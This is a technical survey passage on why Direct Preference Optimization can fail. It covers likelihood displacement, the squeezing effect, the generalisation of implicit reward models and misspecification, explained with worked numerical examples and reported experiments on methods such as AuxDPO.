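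$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the worked pair, *c* is 2, but it can be much larger because every additional token makes a response less likely. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and each extra token has a probability of one half, *c* is about 35. With a beta of 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.031 before the policy prefers the chosen response. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

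They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For Pythia, they followed 1,000 training pairs. When held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly. The training loss fell throughout, mostly because margins grew on pairs already ranked correctly.

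Published chat models did no better. On AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, four models tuned with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% when Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length. To find out how much of this shortfall the objective itself requires, they computed what perfect training would give. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy satisfies

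$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the worked pair and a beta of 0.1, a perfectly trained policy reverses the reference model's order if more than 55% of raters preferred the chosen response. With a beta of 1 the threshold is 88%, so the policy would keep the wrong order if 82% preferred the chosen response. Across a range of betas, the four models' median ideal accuracy was between 93% and 99% without the correction for length, but actual training stops far short of that.

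These results are less damning than the paper's title suggests. Chosen responses are usually longer, which helps explain why the accuracies not corrected for length are below 50%, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. DPO is also designed to change the reference model's probability ratios between chosen and rejected responses, and a policy can change all of these ratios in the right direction while still ranking many pairs in the wrong order.

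During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues measured the model's win rate on 500 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting point. As the weights moved further away, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving. In a second series, they varied the strength of the reference model's term in the loss, and ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the term was strong. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. They used one small, old model and one dataset, so the results are weak evidence of when a modern model's win rate would start to fall. But they show that a developer who watches only the loss on held-out pairs can miss a decline in the model's writing.

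### Why the chosen response can become less likely

In the last row of the first table, the chosen response lost probability although the loss pushes it up. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, looked for an imbalance in the loss itself. Let *x*₁ be the policy's probability for the chosen response divided by the reference model's, and *x*₂ the same ratio for the rejected response. The sizes of the two gradients are then related by

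$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2}\right|$$

At log-probabilities of −39 and −41, *x*₁ is 2.7 and *x*₂ is 0.05, so the loss is 55 times as sensitive to the rejected response's ratio as to the preferred response's. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO learns to avoid rejected responses faster than it learns to produce preferred ones, and that the result depends heavily on the model's probabilities after SFT.

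Feng and colleagues offer no experiments, and the imbalance they describe between the two gradients depends on the choice of variable. The gradients are the same size when taken with respect to log-probabilities. Training also changes the ratios only indirectly, by adjusting parameters that affect both responses at once. In their analysis, the chosen response always receives an upward push, so the imbalance alone cannot explain why its probability falls. The explanation has to come from the shared parameters.

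Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a drop in both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses, relative to their values before training. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Several groups had already observed it and attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the preceding SFT.

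To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with two one-word answers, and repeated this for ten prompts. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. Before DPO, the models went through a round of SFT on the preferred answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while words such as "Maybe" and "No" gained. Training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes". The results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

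The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model computes a hidden representation of the text so far, then scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of this representation with that token's vector. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To raise the odds of "No" against "Never", training moves the hidden representation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of the part of the "No" vector that represents denial.

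In an invented example with a three-word vocabulary, each vector has two coordinates, the first for denial and the second for emphasis. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1), so training moves the hidden representation from, say, (1, −4) to (0, −5).

| Word | Vector | Score before → after | Probability before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | 2 → 0 | 93.6% → 49.8% |
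| Never (rejected) | (3, 1) | −1 → −5 | 4.7% → 0.3% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | −2 → 0 | 1.7% → 49.8% |

"No" was 20 times as likely as "Never" and is now 148 times as likely, so the preference loss has fallen. But "Never" is the stronger denial, and moving the model away from it also makes the model less likely to deny anything. In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, and the theorem of Razin and colleagues covers that change too.

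For longer responses, they derive a measure of similarity from the hidden representations at every token. If *S*<sub>c</sub> is the sum of these representations over the chosen response and *S*<sub>r</sub> the sum over the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

and a higher score should mean more displacement. The derivation treats hidden representations as if training could set each one freely, which no real network allows, so the score needed a test. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by their scores, took groups of 512 pairs from five points of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the further the chosen responses fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores they rose. Edit distance, which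 counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

A second experiment shows that displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals and a reward model decided which was better, so most pairs contained similar responses, like "No" and "Never". After DPO, the models had learned to tell one refusal from another but refused less often. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test requests.

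DPO's results on chat benchmarks suggest that displacement is often harmless there, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. A question about a sourdough starter has many good answers, so a model can shift probability from one to another without its answers getting worse. A mathematics problem has few correct solutions, so probability taken from a correct one is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this reason for linking displacement to the worse mathematics and reasoning that several papers found after DPO.

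### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another mechanism, the squeezing effect, which does not need the two responses to be similar. Pushing down one token's probability raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and the rest lose probability after the softmax.

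Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down only the last. A gradient step of size one on the scores changes the probabilities to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The middle token loses almost five percentage points even though it appears nowhere in the loss, while the rejected token could lose at most one. The less likely the rejected token is initially, the more the other tokens lose relative to the most likely one.

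To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 prompts, they also tracked responses that were not in the training data, including rephrasings of both the chosen and the rejected response. Rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, so the preference partly carried over to new wording. But all the tracked responses became less likely, while the tokens that were already most likely gained probability. The log-probability of the model's most likely next token, summed over every position in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. In their SFT runs, the log-probability of the training responses had risen only from −130 to −90.

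A model's most likely tokens need not form a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO because probability becomes concentrated on these tokens. But eight passes is far more training than DPO usually involves, so the effect should be weaker in a normal run.

They expect less squeezing when the model writes its own training pairs, because responses it has just sampled are relatively likely. But such on-policy data does not always prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs, and displacement still occurred because the two responses in each pair were similar.

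### Remedies and later tests

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model prepared in the usual way, whether ChatGPT or Claude 3 was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. After six passes, these win rates fell to 67% and 54%.

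Another remedy is to filter out the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and training on these raised refusal rates. Filtering helped only when they kept no more than about 15% of the pairs. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping such difficult pairs and training on them differently. Its method, MixDPO, introduces pairs according to their difficulty. In a test with LLaMA-3-8B on UltraFeedback, it did better than both DPO with an added SFT loss and DPOP, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The Zeroth-Order paper also proposes a separate method for low-margin pairs. MixDPO's results suggest that difficult pairs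 can hold useful information. They don't contradict the refusal experiment, which used different data and tested neither MixDPO nor the Zeroth-Order method.

Other remedies change the loss. DPO inherits the Kullback-Leibler penalty from RLHF, which compares the policy with the reference model by applying the function *t* log *t* to the ratio *t* of their probabilities. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers alternatives to this function and proves that avoiding displacement requires one whose lowest point is at a ratio of 1 or more. *t* log *t* does not meet this condition, because its lowest point is at about 0.37. A replacement loss, SquaredPO, was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks and displaced less probability. However, the condition may not be sufficient, and the proof covers the best possible policy but not the training process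 that leads to it. The main experiments used only one model and one dataset.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens. A response's log-probability can fall from −40 to −42 because the probability of a single token drops from 50% to 7%. With a regularisation term aimed at unlikely tokens, the chosen responses kept roughly the same probability throughout DPO training.

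Similar problems occur in models that take images as well as text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the squeezing effect there and attributes it to rejected responses that the model already separates easily from the chosen ones, because their gradients do not shrink enough as the loss becomes small. In *ACPO* (2026), standard DPO first raised the implicit reward of the chosen responses, then lowered it to about +2, while the reward of the rejected responses fell to −25. Because +2 is still positive, the chosen responses remained more likely than under the reference model, though less likely than at their peak. *ACPO* constrains the two rewards differently, so that the chosen reward stays fairly steady and most of the change occurs in the rejected reward.

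### Implicit and explicit reward models on unfamiliar data

Displacement concerns the responses in the training data. One can study whether the preference carries over to new responses by using the DPO policy as a judge. Its implicit reward can rank any pair of responses, as can an explicit reward model trained on the same data.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison with three models of two to seven billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds of reward model did about equally well on the held-out pairs, where the explicit one was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit one was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit one's accuracy was 3% lower on average and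 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward model also did worse when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

One explanation is that DPO has the harder task, since an explicit reward model only has to recognise a good response, while a DPO policy has to become likelier to write it. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, supports this explanation, reporting that generating good answers is harder than telling good from bad and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. It also attributes slow learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens, and proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into log-probabilities. This improved the implicit reward model, but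 a reward built from raw scores is no longer a ratio of probabilities, so the argument that connects the DPO loss with the best policy under RLHF no longer applies.

### Judging correctly without learning to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject this explanation for the difference in accuracy. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. Their theorem is that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if its policy satisfies, for every prompt,

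$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The proof constructs a suitable policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescaling so that the total is one. Rescaling changes all the implicit rewards by the same amount, so the reward of every correct response is still exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one. Because the total was above one before rescaling, the probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β).

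Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, beta is 0.1 and the margin is 1. The factor is then about 22,000, so the policy can separate all correct solutions from all incorrect ones and still write a correct solution only about once in 45,000 attempts. The bound is weaker for larger margins, since a margin of 5 would allow a factor of 10²¹. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might not produce them.

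Training can teach a model to rank pairs correctly without writing any correct responses. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B on descriptions of networks, with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of pairs and the explicit reward model did so in 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward model did not write a single valid route, even for the networks it had trained on.

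This is the clearest case of a policy that ranks pairs almost perfectly but cannot write what it ranks highest. It is also strong evidence against the idea that a DPO policy must learn to write in order to judge. However, it comes from one artificial task and a small model, and it does not show that the difficulty of writing has no effect on the text a policy produces. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may help explain why RLHF and DPO produce policies of different quality, but they object to using it to explain the difference in judging accuracy.

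### Specific tokens and hidden representations

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens in a response. They analyse how one training step on a pair changes the reward of another response, *y*′, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model the change is

$$\Delta r(x', y') = \eta\, w\, \langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \rangle$$

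where η is the learning rate, *w* the gradient weight and *h* the hidden representation of a prompt with its whole response. Only these representations matter. If two responses mean the same and the model represents them similarly, their rewards rise together, even if they have no words in common.

The implicit reward also depends on which tokens match. When a token in the new response matches one in the chosen response, and the model represents the preceding text similarly, the step raises the new response's reward. When the tokens differ but either would fit, the step can lower that reward, because making one token more likely leaves less probability for the other. For example, raising the probability of "hungry" after "the starter is" lowers that of "starving", so a response that says the same thing in other words may lose reward.

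For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that training an implicit reward model does not improve how it ranks tokens missing from the training data. Its accuracy on pairs of these unseen tokens stays at 50%, the same as guessing. The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the softmax's normalising term cancels and each training pair changes only the vectors of its own two tokens. The differences in reward between unseen tokens therefore stay the same. An explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

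Real training also changes the hidden representations, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on complete models. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still made no errors, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the implicit models usually ranked disagreement higher in the new wording.

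With ordinary preference data, the difference was smaller and did not always favour the explicit reward model. The table gives average accuracies for six models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
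| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the explanation best. An implicit reward model that was nearly perfect on its own test set did little better than guessing on mathematics from another source. The chat results are harder to interpret. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the explicit models lead on new wording because they had a larger lead on the original test set. Razin and colleagues reply that new test responses already differ in wording from the training data. Lin and colleagues had found that the two types performed equally well on familiar data,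 and the disagreement between the papers remains unexplained.

Dependence on tokens also doesn't explain why the implicit models were ten points better on mathematics and code after training on chat. Lin and colleagues had not tested such a change of subject. Razin and colleagues leave the question open and expect other factors to affect generalisation too. They ruled out two candidates, the use of representations from the middle of a response and the subtraction of the reference model's log-probability.

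These figures all measure how well a model judges responses. Lin and colleagues also tested whether better judging leads to better writing. They used iterative DPO, in which a policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the result. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2B they started from had a length-controlled win rate of 5.9% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Ordinary DPO raised it to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward labeled the responses, and to 13.9% when an explicit reward model did. Both judges had been trained on the same preference pairs.

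## Preferences and policies the objective cannot represent

DPO can fail even when a developer has unlimited preference data and finds the exact minimum of the loss. Raters' choices between responses may follow a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. Or scores may fit the preferences perfectly, but no setting of the network's parameters gives the policy those scores imply. Statisticians call both cases misspecification, because the truth lies outside the set of answers the method can give.

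### Preferences that no set of scores fits

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. These preferences give a consistent order, with A first and C last. Each rater can be consistent too. For example, the same figures would result if 40% of raters ranked the responses ABC and 15% held each of the rankings ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB.

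Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit these preferences exactly. The log-odds of a 70% preference are 0.847, so A's score would have to be 0.847 above B's, and B's the same amount above C's. A's score would then be 1.695 above C's, which predicts that 84.5% of raters prefer A to C, not 70%. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the scores with the lowest loss put A 0.576 above B and B 0.576 above C. They predict preferences of 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C, and 76% for A over C. More labels would give more precise estimates of the three true preferences but wouldn't change these predictions.

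Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from any such fit. Let *f*\*(A, B) be the true log-odds of preferring A to B. Around the triangle of responses A, B and C, they add up

$$\mathrm{curl} = f^*(A,B) + f^*(B,C) + f^*(C,A)$$

If the log-odds are differences of scores, every score enters this sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that log-odds adding up to zero around every triangle always come from some set of scores. In the example, the sum is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847, or 0.847. The triangle-curl, written *I*, is the average of the square of this sum when three responses are sampled independently from the distribution that supplies the pairs. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

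The triangle-curl limits how low the DPO loss can go. The excess loss is the average loss minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach, including predictors that don't use scores. For the best scores that a given network can produce, Wills and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\, I \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\,E + \frac{1}{24}\, I$$

Here *E* is the network's own approximation error, the mean squared gap between its score differences and those of the ideal scores, which come closest to the true log-odds. The lower bound holds only if all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

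The table gives these results for the example and for a cycle in which 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. (Some raters must contradict themselves to produce a cycle this strong, since consistent raters can produce majorities of at most two thirds in all three comparisons.) The three responses are equally likely, *E* is zero and δ is 0.2. A third of the random pairs contain the same response twice and add no excess loss.

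| | Consistent order | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds around the triangle | 0.85 | 2.54 |
| Triangle-curl | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Best predictions for the three pairs | 64%, 64%, 76% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Lower bound on the excess loss | 0.0011 | 0.0096 |
| Actual excess loss | 0.0056 | 0.0549 |
| Upper bound on the excess loss | 0.0066 | 0.0598 |
| Accuracy that the excess loss could cost | 11 points | 33 points |
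| Accuracy actually lost | none | 13 points |

The row on possible accuracy loss uses the earlier theorem that an excess loss of ε can lower implicit-reward accuracy by at most √(2ε), but that bound is loose here. For the consistent order, accuracy does not fall at all, because the best scores still rank all three pairs correctly. Only the strength of the preferences is wrong. With a beta of 1, DPO would make A 3.2 times as likely relative to C as it was under the reference model, although the raters' odds are only 2.3 to 1. In the cycle, the best scores are all equal, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference model, and none of the preferences in the data affect it.

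A larger network reduces *E* but does not change *I*. For networks built from simple threshold units, Wills and colleagues bound *E* by a constant times (*LN*)<sup>−4α/d</sup>, where *L* and *N* grow with the network's depth and width, *d* is the number of input coordinates, and α, at most one, measures how smooth the ideal scores are. *E* approaches zero as the network grows, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. With 100 input coordinates and α at its maximum, halving the bound requires multiplying *LN* by about 34 million. Real networks may do much better than this worst case. Training on a finite dataset also introduces estimation error, which a larger network can increase.

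Switching to RLHF doesn't help, because an explicit reward model also predicts preferences from score differences. IPO's target is each response's average chance of beating an opponent, which exists whatever the preferences are. In the consistent example, the averages for A, B and C are 63%, 50% and 37% when the opponent is equally likely to be any of the three. But an average can't reproduce three separate comparisons either, and in the cycle all the averages are 50%.

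How much this matters for language models is unknown. Wills and colleagues report no experiments and leave a method of estimating triangle-curl to future work. Estimating it would require several labels on each of the three pairs formed by three responses, which a dataset with one pair per prompt does not contain. Their theory also excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

### DPO as a projection

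The other failure can occur when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, start from the derivation's assumption that the policy can represent any distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards form a small subset of all possible reward functions. Call this subset *R*. If the true reward is *r*\*, Gopalan and colleagues show that minimising the DPO loss selects

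$$\arg\min_{r \in R} \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

where *n* is the number of times that the data compare *y* with *y*′, and *p*<sub>r</sub> is the preference probability that a reward function *r* predicts. This is a projection. Among the rewards that the policy can express, DPO picks the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, and each pair counts in proportion to its frequency in the data.

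If *r*\* belongs to *R*, every term in the sum can be zero at once and the frequencies don't matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the frequencies determine the balance between them.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, which have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the best response a probability proportional to *e*<sup>θ</sup>, the middle one *e*<sup>−θ</sup> and the worst one 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Relative to the worst response, the implicit rewards of the best and middle responses are βθ and −βθ. No value of θ makes both positive, although the true rewards put both responses above the worst one.

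The table shows the results of the example for a beta of 1, with unlimited labels drawn from the true preferences. The last row shows the result of maximising the RLHF objective over the same policies, using the true rewards.

| Method and mix of comparisons | θ | Best, middle, worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90% middle against worst, 5% each of the others | −0.60 | 16%, 54%, 30% | 1.87 |
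| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.43 | 48%, 21%, 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% best against middle, 5% each of the others | 0.49 | 50%, 19%, 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 1.00 | 66%, 9%, 25% | 2.42 |

In the first DPO run, training makes the policy worse. Most of the comparisons favour the middle response over the worst, and the policy can fit them only with a negative θ, which lowers the probability of the best response. Changing only the mix of pairs makes the policy better than the reference model, so the labels are not the cause. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot fall below the reference model's average reward, because the reference model is one of the available policies and incurs no penalty.

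The policy in this example exactly minimises the loss, so a better optimiser would reach the same policy. The likelihood displacement in the last section, by contrast, came from the path that training takes. The example also does not depend on missing responses, because the reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

One parameter for three responses is a much tighter restriction than any language model has. Counting parameters supports the claim that the true reward will usually lie outside *R*, but it doesn't show how far. A network with billions of parameters may approximate the true reward closely enough on ordinary prompts that the mix of pairs makes little difference.

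### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues derive a repair from the way RLHF behaves when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. In that regime, many different reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. Adding an offset δ to the rewards changes nothing if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

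When the condition holds, the parameter changes due to the offsets cancel out on average. In the example, θ shifts probability between the best and the middle response, so adding the same amount to both rewards does not change RLHF's first step.

AuxDPO adds such an offset to each implicit reward in the DPO loss and trains the offsets together with the policy. With θ at 0.5 and an offset of 1.5 for both the best and the middle response, the three rewards in the example become 2, 1 and 0. The differences between them now match those between the true rewards, so every pair fits, whatever the mix of comparisons, and the average reward is 2.20.

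RLHF reached 2.42, because the condition describes only small steps away from the reference model and a beta of 1 allows large ones. At a beta of 10, AuxDPO's θ would be 0.050 and RLHF's 0.053. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the two agree to any desired accuracy once beta is large enough. In practice, beta is often around 0.1, far below the values the proof covers.

On real data, AuxDPO trains one offset for each response in the dataset, so 200,000 pairs require 400,000 offsets. A dataset usually contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only offsets of zero meet the condition exactly, a problem that doesn't appear in the three-response example. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty on each training batch and stop the offsets from shrinking to zero. Their theorem doesn't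 cover this version, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

They compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of the tests was MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. To train on MMLU-Pro, they turned 80% of its questions into preference pairs, with the correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong answer as the rejected one. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B generated the correct answer after this training. Before preference training, it answered 25.4% of the questions correctly.

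| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also produced higher ranking accuracy than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test set and training data. The gap was widest after training on UltraFeedback and testing on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In that setting, DPO lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8% relative to the untuned model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. But IPO did better than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro with the 1-billion-parameter model after training on UltraFeedback.

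Gopalan and colleagues also froze parts of the smaller models. If misspecification explains the gains, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change, and its lead over DPO was indeed large when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter inside it. The explanation fits less well with AuxDPO's larger lead on test data unlike the training data, because the theory concerns how well a policy can fit preferences on the data it trains on. The experiments also include no RLHF run, so they don't test whether AuxDPO achieves its purpose of bringing the policy closer to RLHF's solution.

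### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

In RLHF, the reward model can also be too limited to express the true reward. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and evaluate each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

A single example covers all four combinations. It has two good responses with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference model assigns all three the same probability, and beta is 0.1. The restriction requires the bad response's score to lie exactly midway between the scores of the good ones, which rules out the true rewards. Shi and colleagues apply this restriction to the policy or to the reward model, and the table gives the resulting values of the objective.

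| What is restricted | RLHF | DPO | General result of Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 | Both reach the ideal policy |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| Reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal |

When only the policy is restricted, DPO leaves θ unchanged. Raising one good response above the bad one lowers the other good one below it by the same amount, so the comparisons push θ equally in opposite directions. RLHF, given the true rewards, finds a policy that produces one good response almost all the time and almost never the other. When only the reward model is restricted, the same cancellation occurs in reward learning. The reward model gives every response the same score, so RLHF has no reward differences with which to improve the policy.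 DPO doesn't use that model and reaches the ideal policy. Gopalan and colleagues object that this example is degenerate because its symmetry keeps DPO from changing the policy, whereas their own example shows that DPO can make the policy worse.

If the reward model and the policy are both restricted but in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can perform better, even when RLHF has a more expressive reward model or DPO a more expressive policy. Shi and colleagues explain all of these cases by comparing RLHF's learned reward with DPO's implicit one. Each method produces the best available policy for its own reward, and the better method is usually the one whose reward leads to better behaviour under the true reward.

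Online DPO can change the outcome because new pairs from the current policy shift the weights in Gopalan and colleagues' projection towards the responses that the policy now writes. Shi and colleagues find a numerical example in which the policy and the reward model share the same restriction and online DPO beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO. But when they tested a restricted policy with a perfect reward model, online DPO ended at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO. That test used PILAF, a way of sampling pairs that makes the gradient of online DPO approximate that of the RLHF objective. This approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows.

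### Why a policy has the harder function to fit

A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to turn the same reward into a probability for every token before the rest of the response exists. Shi and colleagues write the ideal policy's next-token distribution as

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(y_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

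$$q^*(y_t) = \begin{cases} r^*(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response} \\ \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(q^*(s)/\beta)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *s* is the next token after *y*<sub>t</sub>. The value *q*\* of a token is a kind of average over the rewards of all the ways in which the reference model might continue, with extra weight on the high ones.

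Suppose that an answer about the sourdough starter can begin with "No" or with "Sourdough", and that beta is 1. After "No", the reference model writes an excellent answer with a reward of 2 in 10% of cases and a useless one with a reward of 0 in the rest. After "Sourdough", it always writes a mediocre answer with a reward of 1. The value of "No" is then 0.49 and that of "Sourdough" is 1, so the ideal policy makes "Sourdough" more likely, even though the best answer begins with "No". If the reference model wrote the excellent answer after "No" half the time, the value of "No" would be 1.43 and the ideal policy would make "No" more likely instead. The rewards are the same in both cases, so a reward model could stay the same, but the policy has to learn something different for each reference model.

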